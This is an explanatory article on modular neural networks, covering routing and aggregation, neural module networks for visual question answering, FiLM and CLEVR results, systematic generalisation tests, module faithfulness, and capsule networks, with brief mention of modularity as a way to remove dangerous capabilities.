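# Modular neural networks: why most lost to single jointly trained models, and what that means for safety designs

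## What makes a neural network modular, and what modularity was meant to give

A modular neural network has distinct parts, called modules, each with its own job. The alternative is a monolithic model, a single network that developers train jointly on all their data, with no part intended to work separately or be removed. Researchers have built modular networks since the late 1980s. They took the idea partly from engineering, where machines and programs consist of replaceable components, and partly from evidence in neuroscience that damage to one region of the brain can destroy one ability and leave others intact. Monolithic models replaced most of these designs, but many large language models now use a related one, the mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks run at a time. Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have returned to modules as a way to confine dangerous abilities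 to parts that a developer can switch off.

### Parameters, layers and training

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of parameters, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each entry in such a list is called a unit, or neuron.

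Training starts from random parameters. The network processes a small batch of examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. Every parameter moves slightly in its direction, and the steps repeat with another batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. In end-to-end training, the error in the final output determines the changes to all the parts at once, and nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute.

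Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same layout. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each block has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first. The MLP, a short run of ordinary layers, then works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list of numbers, called the residual stream, so later blocks can use anything that earlier blocks have added. Because all the blocks share this one channel, a transformer is an unpromising place to look for cleanly divided parts.

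### Modules, routing and aggregation

Researchers don't agree on what "modular" means. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found that authors in different fields usually pick one or two properties, such as replaceable, reusable, autonomous or specialised, and call whatever has them modular. Their own definition covers anything that breaks down into parts, which makes every network with layers modular. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing designs, in which a module is a set of parameters meant to do one identifiable job and connected to the rest of the network through a limited interface.

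Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, separate three functions in any such system. The computation function is what each module does to its input. The routing function decides which modules handle a given input, and the aggregation function combines what they produce. Most often the combination is a weighted sum:

y = α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + … + αₙfₙ(x)

Here x is the input, fⱼ(x) is the output of module j, and αⱼ is the score that the routing function gives to that module. Routing can be fixed, as when a designer sends all French text to a French module, or learned, in which case the router has its own parameters. It can also be soft, where the scores are fractions that add up to one and every module runs, or hard, where each score is 0 or 1 and the modules that score 0 need not run.

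Hard routing takes less compute to run but is difficult to train. Salatiello (2026) explains in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* that plain gradient descent cannot train it end-to-end, because a tiny change in the router's parameters usually leaves an all-or-nothing choice unchanged, which gives a gradient of zero. Designers have instead used reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or random sampling of the choices.

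An early example has all three functions. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (Jacobs and Jordan, 1990) used a task in which one of nine shapes appears at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and the system must report either what the shape is or where it is. The system had three "expert" networks of different sizes and a gating network, which received only the name of the current task. The gating network computed a raw score sⱼ for each expert and turned it into a weight, αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), so that the weights were positive and added up to one. During training, each expert learned from an example in proportion to the probability that it, rather than another expert, accounted for the right answer. An expert with a small lead on one task therefore learned more from that task's examples, and its lead grew. The smallest expert, which had no hidden layer, always ended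 up with the "where" task, which doesn't need one, and a larger expert always ended up with the "what" task.

### Specialisation and separability

The shapes and places came from an older experiment. In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) trained networks to identify both a shape and its location at once. In some networks, every hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) connected to every output. In others, the hidden units formed two groups, one connected only to the shape outputs and the other only to the location outputs.

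Specialisation is the degree to which a part of a network responds to one kind of input or task. A hidden unit in the shared network is specialised if, for example, it responds strongly to shape and hardly at all to place. But the unit is still connected to the location outputs, and deleting it may disturb them by an amount that can't be predicted from its responses. In the split network, deleting the whole location group leaves the shape answers unchanged, because no connection runs from that group to the shape outputs. The location group is separable, meaning that one can remove it, replace it or use it alone with a predictable effect on the rest of the network.

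Even in this toy task, Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting the hidden units helped only when both groups had enough units. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria later used simulated evolution to choose both the wiring and the training rule for the same task, rewarding fast learning. The evolved networks shared all their hidden units and learned all 81 combinations of shape and place in about 18 passes through the data. Earlier experiments had favoured the split design because they used an error measure that barely corrects badly wrong outputs, so interference between the two tasks did lasting harm. A better error measure removed most of that harm, and the flexibility of shared units then mattered more. Evolution favoured the split design again when Bullinaria allowed only half of the possible connections or fewer. For a different pair of tasks,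 it favoured the split design at every level of connectivity, and Bullinaria concluded that the advantage depends on the problem.

Researchers can't tell from a larger network's wiring whether its functions are separable, so they have to test for it. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) object that much research instead measures the selectivity of single neurons, which their experiments show can be badly misleading. They trained recurrent networks on eleven simple cognitive tasks and compared two unrelated ones. In one type of network, 30% of the neurons looked specialised for one task or the other, yet deleting them gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because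 the unintended damage outweighed the intended effect. The same networks scored 0.47 after a linear change of coordinates, in which each new coordinate mixes many neurons. They therefore had separable parts, but along directions that don't correspond to single neurons. Networks whose neurons do divide up by task scored 0.59 without the change of coordinates.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) silenced the 2% of MLP neurons most selective for a given domain in three small open models. Languages could be cleanly separated this way. In Mistral-7B, silencing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, a very large increase, and the loss on English by 0.013. Academic subjects could not be separated. None of 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject group, although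 a simple classifier could tell the groups apart from the models' internal activity more than 85% of the time.

Even for languages, the separation was incomplete. Silencing the neurons selective for computer code lowered the models' scores on school maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing the same number of neurons at random. A part can therefore look separable on every function measured and still serve another that wasn't measured. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separable parts form only where the training text divides at the level of tokens, as English and Chinese do, but eight domains are weak evidence that such parts form nowhere else. They also looked at single neurons, so separable parts for academic subjects might still exist along the mixed directions that Saha and colleagues describe.

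Building a division into a network's wiring does not guarantee that its parts will specialize. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two sub-networks of 100 neurons each and showed each a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, the halves needed to exchange only one bit, indicating whether a digit was odd or even. On two of three measures, each half began to concentrate on its own digit only when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible connections between them existed. With more connections, the halves became entangled, though a diagram of the network would still have shown two obvious clusters. The limited interface in the definition of a module may therefore need to have very few connections.

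### The promised benefits, and three tests

The hopes for modular networks have changed little over the years. One is that modules can be reused in new combinations. Ruder and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated examples of grammatical parsing. Developers can train one module for Guaraní and another for parsing, then combine them to parse Guaraní, a task neither was trained on. Another hope is that a network could learn new tasks without losing old ones. When a single network learns a new task, gradient descent may overwrite parameters that an old task depends on, and separate parameters would protect them. Modularity could also reduce the computation per input, because a model can store many parameters and use only a few at a time. Finally, people could inspect and understand a module that had one job, and remove it if it were faulty or unwanted.

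Lower cost needs nothing more than routing. A network can skip nine-tenths of its parameters on every input and still contain no part that anyone could take out, use elsewhere or understand. Three tests check for those other properties:

- Removal: after an ablation, which sets the part's parameters or outputs to zero, the part's own job should fail and all other jobs should go on as before.
- Reuse: the same part should serve wherever the same job comes up, whether in a new combination or in another network, with little or no retraining.
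- Reading: a person should be able to state what the part does, and the statement should predict what happens when the part is active or missing.

The first two have a long history in engineering. Salatiello cites six operations that Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark identified in modular design, among them "excluding" (dropping a module that a system does not need) and "porting" (using it in a new system). The third is stricter than it may seem. The label "code neurons" fits what Armstrong and colleagues saw those neurons respond to, but no one would have predicted the damage to maths from that label.

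A network can have parts that are more or less removable without reusing them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. An engineer would build one adder and use it for both sums, but gradient descent produced two. When the researchers deleted every weight needed for the first sum, a feedforward network still got the second right 94% of the time, and a recurrent one practically always. Csordás and colleagues suspect that sending data to a shared module is hard to learn when the same weights must both route the data and transform it.

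A modular design that passes the tests succeeds only if it reaches higher accuracy than a monolithic model for the same amount of compute (the arithmetic spent on training and running it) and developers adopt it in the systems they deploy. Adoption is a separate requirement because theoretical savings may not occur on real hardware. For example, networks with most of their weights set to zero should take little compute, but Ruder and colleagues note that graphics processors handle such sparse tables of weights so inefficiently that developers usually store and process the zeros anyway.

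Safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting separable parts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that ordinary training is based only on a network's inputs and outputs, without regard to the internal mechanisms on which transparency and the absence of harmful capabilities depend. If a harmful capability were located in a known region of the network, a developer could delete that region. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with small extra modules beside each MLP, one for each restricted kind of knowledge. The developer can switch these modules on or off to give the same model different sets of capabilities.

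## Neural module networks: a new network assembled for each question

A neural module network is assembled anew for each question. The system picks modules from a shared stock, connects them in an order that suits the question, and runs the resulting network. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015) for visual question answering, which means answering a written question about a picture. The conference version was *Neural Module Networks* (2016). The researchers had noticed that "Where is the dog?" shares one step with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?". A module that finds dogs could serve both dog questions, and one that names places could serve both "where" questions.

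### From a question to a network

The system first runs the question through an ordinary grammatical parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. It keeps the words most closely tied to the question word, drops articles and auxiliary verbs, and turns what remains into a short expression. "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck), and a question about whether any circle has a square beside it becomes is(circle, next-to(square)).

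Fixed rules then turn the expression into a layout, which lists the modules and their connections. A word with nothing inside its brackets becomes an "attend" module. A word with one argument becomes a "re-attend" module, and a point where two branches meet becomes a "combine" module. The outermost word becomes a "measure" module if the answer is yes or no, and a "classify" module otherwise. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" gives a layout of five modules:

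measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

The modules pass heat maps of the picture to one another, and the network runs from the innermost brackets outwards:

1. Attend[red] applies a learned set of weights at every position in the picture and produces a heat map with high values where something is red.
2. Attend[circle] does the same for circles, with weights of its own.
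3. Re-attend[above], a small two-layer network, turns the circle map into a new map whose high values lie above the circles.
4. Combine[and] merges this map with the red map and keeps only the positions that are high in both.
5. Measure[is] receives the merged map without the picture, and answers yes if any high values remain.

A classify module would receive the picture as well as the map, because it has to name a colour or an object in the marked region.

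The modules learn these behaviours through end-to-end training on pictures, questions and answers. The word in square brackets only determines which parameters the system loads, so attend[circle] starts out no better at finding circles than at finding dogs. It learns to find circles because it appears in many questions, combined with many different modules, and finding circles is the behaviour that helps in all of them. Modules for common words are trained far more often than modules for rare ones, so Andreas and colleagues used a version of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight.

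They first tested the design on SHAPES, a synthetic set of 244 yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% correctly. A monolithic network scored 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% achieved by always giving the most common answer. The modules also recombined as intended. When the module network was trained without any questions that needed six modules, it still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly.

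Photographs were harder. On the VQA dataset, which has more than 200,000 images with three questions each, the training questions required 1,995 module instances in 66,549 layouts, none with more than four modules. The modules alone scored 42.7%, while an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network that processes text one word at a time) scored 48.8% from the question alone. Andreas and colleagues therefore added an LSTM and averaged its predictions with those of the modules. This raised the score to 54.8%, compared with 53.7% for the best monolithic network in their comparison.

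They gave two reasons for adding the LSTM. First, the parser discards grammar that affects the answer. For example, it turns both "what is flying" and "what are flying" into what(fly), although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". Second, an LSTM learns what is likely in general, such as that a bear is probably brown. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean that the record-setting system relied a good deal on an ordinary network with no modules.

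### Learning the layout

The parser was a weak point. It turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), which lost so much of the question that no arrangement of modules could recover it. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues kept the parser but used it only to propose several layouts, and trained a small network to choose among them. Because this is hard routing, they trained the chooser by reinforcement learning. It sampled a layout, then learned to favour that layout more strongly the higher the probability the resulting network gave to the correct answer. Accuracy on VQA rose only from 58.7% to 59.4%, and the system did best there with very simple layouts. Most questions people ask about photographs need only one or two steps, which leaves little for composition to improve.

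*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) soon provided a benchmark with longer questions. It contains generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions designed to leave few statistical shortcuts. A typical question asks for the size of a cylinder, which the system can identify only by starting from a big sphere, finding the brown metal object to its left, and then looking left again. Each question comes with a program that gives the correct steps. In an example from *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, the steps are to filter for red objects, move to what lies left of them, and count. These programs made CLEVR well suited to testing module networks, since researchers could train a system on the correct layouts or withhold them and see whether the system found them on its own.

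The original parser failed on CLEVR's questions. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a recurrent network that reads the question and writes out a layout one module at a time. This network reached 69.0% accuracy when it had to find layouts by trial and error, about the same as a monolithic network with attention (68.5%). On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as whether they have the same colour, it scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues then used hand-written rules to convert CLEVR's programs into layouts and trained the network to imitate them, which raised accuracy to 78.9%. Further training by trial and error raised it to 83.7%, so this method could improve good layouts even though it had not worked well for finding them from scratch.

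Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, reduced the amount of hand design. They used the same design, a small block of convolutional layers, for nearly every module, whereas Hu and colleagues had given each type of module its own equations. A program generator translated the question into a program, and an execution engine assembled the matching modules. Trained with all 700,000 programs, the system scored 96.9% on CLEVR, while human workers scored 92.6% on the same test. With only 18,000 training programs it still scored 95.4%, though CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs.

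The model still needed some correct programs for training. Johnson and colleagues explain that the generator has to write the right program before its functions have any meaning, while the modules have to learn those functions from programs that may not match the question. They therefore trained the generator on correct programs first, then the modules, then both together. Csordás and colleagues suspected a similar difficulty in their networks that never learned to share one adder.

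### FiLM and the CLEVR scores

A few months later, a network with no modules beat all of these. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, started from an ordinary image network, which represents a picture as a stack of feature maps, each recording where one learned feature occurs. A recurrent network reads the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each map F. The image network then replaces the map with

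FiLM(F) = γF + β

In FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), the question can use these two numbers to amplify a feature, reverse its sign or, when γ is zero, switch it off. Every question passes through the same layers in the same order, and training uses only pictures, questions and answers.

The table gives the CLEVR scores. The relation network in it is another monolithic design, which compares every pair of positions in the picture.

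| Model | Built from modules | Program labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with stacked attention | No | None | 68.5% to 76.6%, depending on the implementation |
| End-to-end module network, trial and error only | Yes | None | 69.0% |
| Original module network with expert layouts | Yes | Layouts derived from CLEVR's programs | 72.1% |
| End-to-end module network, imitation then trial and error | Yes | Layouts derived from CLEVR's programs | 83.7% |
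| Program generator and execution engine | Yes | 9,000 programs | 88.6% |
| Program generator and execution engine | Yes | 18,000 programs | 95.4% |
| Program generator and execution engine | Yes | 700,000 programs | 96.9% |
| Relation network | No | None | 95.5% |
| FiLM | No | None | 97.7% |
| Human workers | – | – | 92.6% |

Perez and colleagues describe FiLM as roughly halving the best previous error, from 4.5% to 2.3%. The 4.5% was the relation network's error, the lowest among earlier models trained without program labels. FiLM's error was also about a quarter lower than that of the module network trained with 700,000 programs, although that network's training included the correct reasoning steps for every question and FiLM's included none. The only module network in the table trained without programs was almost 29 points less accurate than FiLM.

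FiLM's lead was larger on questions written by people. Johnson and colleagues had asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR scenes that would be hard for a smart robot to answer. After further training on these questions, their module network scored 66.6% and FiLM scored 75.9%. A module network can only express what its functions allow. For example, no combination of CLEVR's functions answers "What color is the object with a unique shape?", because none picks out a unique shape. Johnson and colleagues point out that adding a module by hand is easy, but building a system that detects the gap and fills it by itself was an open problem.

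Assembling a new network for each question also slows computation. Graphics processors are fast because they apply one operation to many examples at once, but in Johnson and colleagues' system each question in a batch might need a different network, so their software processed the questions one by one. FiLM uses the same layers for every question, so it can process a whole batch at once.

Something like a division of labour appeared inside FiLM. When Perez and colleagues plotted the γ and β values for 3,000 questions, those in the first layer grouped by low-level function, such as whether the question concerned colour or shape. Those in the last layer grouped by high-level function, such as comparing two objects or naming a property. They call this "a sort of function-based modularity without an architectural prior". But all the settings act on the same feature maps, so this specialisation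 gives no reason to expect that anyone could remove the ability to compare colours and leave the rest intact.

### Combinations the network has never seen

High accuracy on CLEVR doesn't show whether modules are worth having, because its test questions resemble its training questions. People who understand "violin", "car" and "under" can say whether a violin is under a car, even if they have never been asked that before. Researchers call this ability systematic generalisation, and recombining modules should provide it.

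*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced SQOOP, a minimal test of this kind of generalization. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, and the test uses all the other pairs. The training set stays at a million examples, so the network is trained on many pictures but few pairs of characters.

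A module network with a tree layout solved this version almost perfectly. In the tree, one module can find the first character and another the second, while a third compares the two positions without needing to know which characters they belong to. FiLM got 35% of the unseen pairs wrong, although its error was below 1% when training covered every pair. MAC, another network without separate modules, averaged 14% errors, but 3 of its 15 runs did nearly as well as the tree. In those runs, one unit had learned to focus on the first character's name and another on the second's, so training had by chance produced the same division of work that is built into the tree.

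This is the best evidence in favour of module networks, but the result depended on how the modules were arranged. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, each feeding the next, the network did barely better than chance on unseen pairs, and worse than FiLM. The chain could learn the task when training included all the pairs. The benefit therefore came from a person who knew the problem was tree-shaped and arranged the modules to match, not from the modules alone.

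Training did not reliably find that shape. Bahdanau and colleagues let a network learn how much weight to give the tree and the chain. With one type of module, when the tree's starting probability was 10%, it fell to zero and the network got 48% of the unseen pairs wrong. When it started at 90%, the network kept the tree and got 0.4% wrong. In this hardest version, both layouts can fit the training questions, so the training error does little to shift the network from the layout it already favors. A real task would have an enormous number of possible layouts, and Bahdanau and colleagues note that even a 10% chance of the right one would then be very lucky. Slightly richer data helped considerably in a related experiment, where the layout was fixed and each module had to learn which word of the question to use. The average error was 27% with one partner per character, but with two partners,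 nine runs out of ten were almost perfect.

How finely to divide the work is a separate choice. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared three degrees of division: one module for everything, one for each group of related sub-tasks (all colours, say), and one for each sub-task (red, green and so on). They varied the degree separately in the image encoder, which processes the picture first, in the middle modules, and in the final classifier. The test pictures showed handwritten digits in combinations of colour, size and brightness missing from the training set. Every design scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, using one module per group worked best, sometimes by about 15 percentage points. The gain came mainly from dividing the image encoder, which earlier module networks had nearly always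 shared. Ten times as much training data made no difference, so the finest division did not do worse merely because each module had too few examples.

D'Amario and colleagues then applied the finding to CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR in which the colours of cubes and cylinders swap between training and testing. A leading module network scored 73.2% on the swapped colours with a shared image encoder, and 77.3% with a separate encoder for each of eight groups of functions. The separate encoders lowered its accuracy on familiar colours from 98.0% to 94.4%. D'Amario and colleagues had supplied the correct layout for every question, while FiLM had reached 75.6% on the swapped colours without layouts in Perez and colleagues' experiments. A developer who used separate encoders would lose 3.6 points on familiar colours to beat FiLM by around two points on swapped ones, and would also need a source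 of correct layouts.

The CoGenT scores also make it unclear what the modules had learned. The accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' network fell from 96.6% to 73.7% when the colours were swapped, and on questions about shape or colour it did no better than a monolithic network. They did not find this surprising, because a network that has never seen a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape. The module called "red" may detect something closer to "red and not a cube", and the training data contain no examples that would distinguish the two.

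### Modules that did not do what their names said

If modules did what their names describe, anyone could read a network's program and know how it reached an answer. Early papers used selected examples as evidence that they did. Johnson and colleagues showed that changing "left" to "right" in a program moved the network's focus to the appropriate objects, and concluded that the modules performed their intended functions.

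*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) systematically checked whether modules produce the outputs they should, using two harder datasets. In NLVR2, the system judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and in DROP, it answers questions about passages of text. For 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP examples, people marked what each module in the correct program ought to output. The paper calls a network "module-wise faithful" if its modules produce those outputs.

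Ordinary module networks weren't faithful, even when given the correct program. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters them for black ones, counts both sets and checks whether the counts are equal. In one example, a network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed a dog that wasn't black. That module had done both the finding and the filtering. Training only on final answers doesn't penalize this, because the answer is right either way.

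An earlier example was seen as a strength. In one of Hu and colleagues' networks, a "find" module meant to locate a red metallic object also responded to the word "right" in the question. They suggested that it was narrowing its search to the left half of the picture because a later module would look to the right of whatever it found. This is an efficient way to answer the question, but it makes the module's name misleading.

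Subramanian and colleagues propose remedies that all limit what a module can do or what information it receives. A powerful "count" module with access to the picture can learn to find and filter by itself, which leaves the modules beneath it with little to learn. The researchers compared this module with one that only adds up the probabilities it receives, and with another that has fewer than 300 parameters and corrects for overlapping boxes. They also trained "find" and "filter" directly on examples with known correct outputs. Modern language networks mix information from the whole sentence into the representation of each word, so a module that receives "dogs" may also receive traces of "black". The researchers prevented this by giving the module the word without its context. Together, the changes made the modules much more faithful but slightly reduced accuracy.

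That result is encouraging for anyone who wants readable modules, but the readability required extra labels and a narrower interface. Dividing the network into modules was not enough, just as wiring two clusters was not enough to make Béna and Goodman's sub-networks specialise. Convenient shortcuts also work against readability. For DROP, Subramanian and colleagues describe an "extract-answer" module that skips the reasoning steps and predicts the answer directly. It can raise accuracy on questions the other modules can't express, but whenever the system selects it, the readable modules get no training.

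### Programs that call ready-made models

By 2023, researchers had found a way to keep the program without training the modules together. VisProg, by Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, and ViperGPT, by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, both use a large language model to write a short program for each question. In these early examples of language models using tools, the program calls existing vision models, such as an object detector, and uses ordinary code for steps like counting and comparing.

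This removes two of the obstacles to module networks. The language model can already break down a question, so nobody has to supply thousands of correct layouts or search for them by reinforcement learning. In ViperGPT the program is ordinary Python, with loops and conditions, so it can express the question about the object with a unique shape by going through the shapes, counting the objects of each, and reporting the colour of the object whose shape occurs once.

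The modules also perform their intended functions more reliably. Each vision model was trained separately, and errors in the final answer do not change it, so a detector cannot gradually take over the work of a filter. A developer can replace the detector with a better one without changing the rest of the program. But the parts also never adapt to one another. If the detector misses a dog, the count is wrong, and no later training adjusts the other steps to compensate.

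## Capsule networks: routing parts to wholes

Neural module networks take their structure from a question, through a parser or a program, whereas capsule networks were an attempt to find structure in the picture itself. A picture has a hierarchy of parts and wholes, much as a sentence has a grammar. Strokes make up a digit, for example, and eyes, a nose and a mouth make up a face. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on this idea since the 1970s. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described a network meant to build a new hierarchy of this kind, called a parse tree, for each picture.

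### What capsules were meant to fix

The standard image network at the time was the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Each kernel detects one feature wherever it appears. Many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small region and discards its exact position. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes one consequence, the "Picasso problem": a network may classify a picture as a face because it contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, even if they are in the wrong places.

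Changes of viewpoint are also difficult. A kernel that detects an upright nose works anywhere in the picture but may miss a tilted one. The designer can add more detectors or training pictures, but Sabour and colleagues argue that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary.

A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length, always below 1, represents the probability that a particular thing is present. Its direction represents the thing's properties, especially its pose (position, size and orientation). If a digit tilts, its capsule's arrow should turn without getting shorter. A nose has the same place relative to its face from every viewpoint, so a single table of weights could convert any pose of the nose into the matching pose of the face.

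In theory, capsules look like good modules. Each has one function and outputs only 8 or 16 numbers, and the network recomputes the routing for every image.

### Votes and agreement

Suppose that capsule i in one layer outputs the vector uᵢ. For every capsule j in the layer above, the network computes a vote, which is a prediction of capsule j's pose based on part i alone:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

Gradient descent learns the table of weights Wᵢⱼ in the usual way. The network then decides how much each vote counts. It keeps a score bᵢⱼ for each pair of capsules, starting at zero, and repeats four steps, usually three times:

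1. Turn the scores into shares, cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), so that the shares of each lower capsule add up to one.
2. Add up the weighted votes for each upper capsule, sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
3. "Squash" the total so that its length stays below 1 and its direction doesn't change, vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) × (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖), where ‖sⱼ‖ is the length of sⱼ.
4. Measure how well each vote agrees with the result and add this to the score, bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ. The dot product ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so it is large when both arrows are long and point the same way.

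Sabour and colleagues call this routing by agreement. Parts of the same object should make matching predictions about it, and predictions are unlikely to match by chance.

In a small example with invented numbers, the lower layer has one capsule each for a loop and a stroke, and the upper layer has one each for the digits 9 and 6. Both digits consist of a loop and a stroke, so only the arrangement can distinguish them. In the input image, the loop is above the stroke. Both parts predict the same position for a 9, and both votes are (2, 0). In a 6, the loop would have to be the lower half and the stroke the upper half. The loop therefore predicts a 6 higher up, with the vote (2, 0), and the stroke predicts one lower down, with the vote (0, 2).

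In the first round every share is 0.5. The total for the 9 is (2, 0), and squashing reduces its length from 2 to 4/5, or 0.80. The total for the 6 is (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, so squashing reduces its length to 2/3, or 0.67, and each coordinate to 0.47. Each vote for the 9 has an agreement of 2 × 0.80 = 1.60 with the squashed total, and each vote for the 6 has an agreement of 2 × 0.47 = 0.94. The new share for the 9 is exp(1.60) / (exp(1.60) + exp(0.94)), or 0.66.

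| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that each part gives to the 9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Share that each part gives to the 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Total input to the 9 | (2, 0) | (2.63, 0) |
| Total input to the 6 | (1, 1) | (0.68, 0.68) |
| Output length for the 9 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Output length for the 6 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

A third round would start with a share of 0.85 for the 9. The 9 was already ahead after the first round, which used equal shares, and the second round only widened its lead.

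### The first results

The 2017 network, CapsNet, was small. Two ordinary convolutional layers produced 1,152 capsules of 8 numbers each, and these sent votes to ten capsules of 16 numbers each, one capsule per digit. Routing took place only between the two capsule layers. During training, a decoder network redrew the picture from the correct digit's capsule, which encouraged that capsule to record how the digit was written as well as which digit it was.

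On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, CapsNet misclassified 0.25% of the 10,000 test images. A convolutional network with about four times as many parameters misclassified 0.39%, or 14 more images. Routing contributed little to this difference, since CapsNet's error was 0.29% with a single round of routing, in which all shares are equal. Without the decoder, three rounds did no better than one.

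Routing helped more with overlapping digits. Sabour and colleagues laid pairs of digits on top of each other, so that the boxes around them overlapped by 80% on average. CapsNet's error was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network with twice as many parameters. With one round of routing, CapsNet's error was 7.5%, so most of the gain came from the later rounds. A third test used affNIST, a set of MNIST digits that are slightly rotated, stretched or skewed. When trained only on ordinary digits, CapsNet scored 79% and a convolutional network scored 66%.

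CapsNets did poorly on photographs, as module networks had. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of seven CapsNets had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as convolutional networks when they were first tried on it. Sabour and colleagues explained that capsules do best when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for that. They expected that it would take "a lot more small insights" for capsules to outperform a mature technology.

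### Were the gains due to routing?

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested which components of CapsNet mattered. They found that the convolutional network in the affNIST comparison was a weak baseline because it lacked global average pooling, a common final step that averages each feature over the whole picture. CapsNet was meant to replace pooling, but a simple network with global average pooling scored 94.1% on affNIST with fewer than half of CapsNet's parameters. CapsNet itself improved from 79% to 82% without routing.

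Gu and colleagues confirmed that routing helps on overlapping digits, where CapsNet scored 93.3% with routing and 90.1% with equal shares. But a convolutional network with larger kernels scored 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for the best CapsNet. A different convolutional network had won on affNIST, and it did much worse than CapsNet on overlapping digits. Gu and colleagues found no single convolutional network that won every test.

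Gu and colleagues also examined the most promising evidence that people could interpret capsules. Sabour and colleagues had changed one number at a time in a digit's capsule and redrawn the digit with the decoder. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled features such as stroke thickness. Gu and colleagues got the same effect in a convolutional network by adding the decoder and the squashing function, and they found that routing weakened it.

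Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already tested five routing algorithms against two controls, one with equal shares and one with random shares. On CIFAR-10, the original algorithm scored 88.4% after three rounds, while equal shares scored 90.9% and random shares 91.1%. Only one of the five did better than both its controls, and its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Using two to five layers of capsules instead of one did not improve results. Regrouping the neurons into arbitrary capsules did not hurt results either, which suggests that the original groups were not meaningful units.

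One reason to treat Paik and colleagues' results with caution is that they placed the capsules on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have left little for routing to improve. They also saw no improvement with a two-layer network, but in a later experiment with less powerful networks beneath the capsules, routing did help on CIFAR-10.

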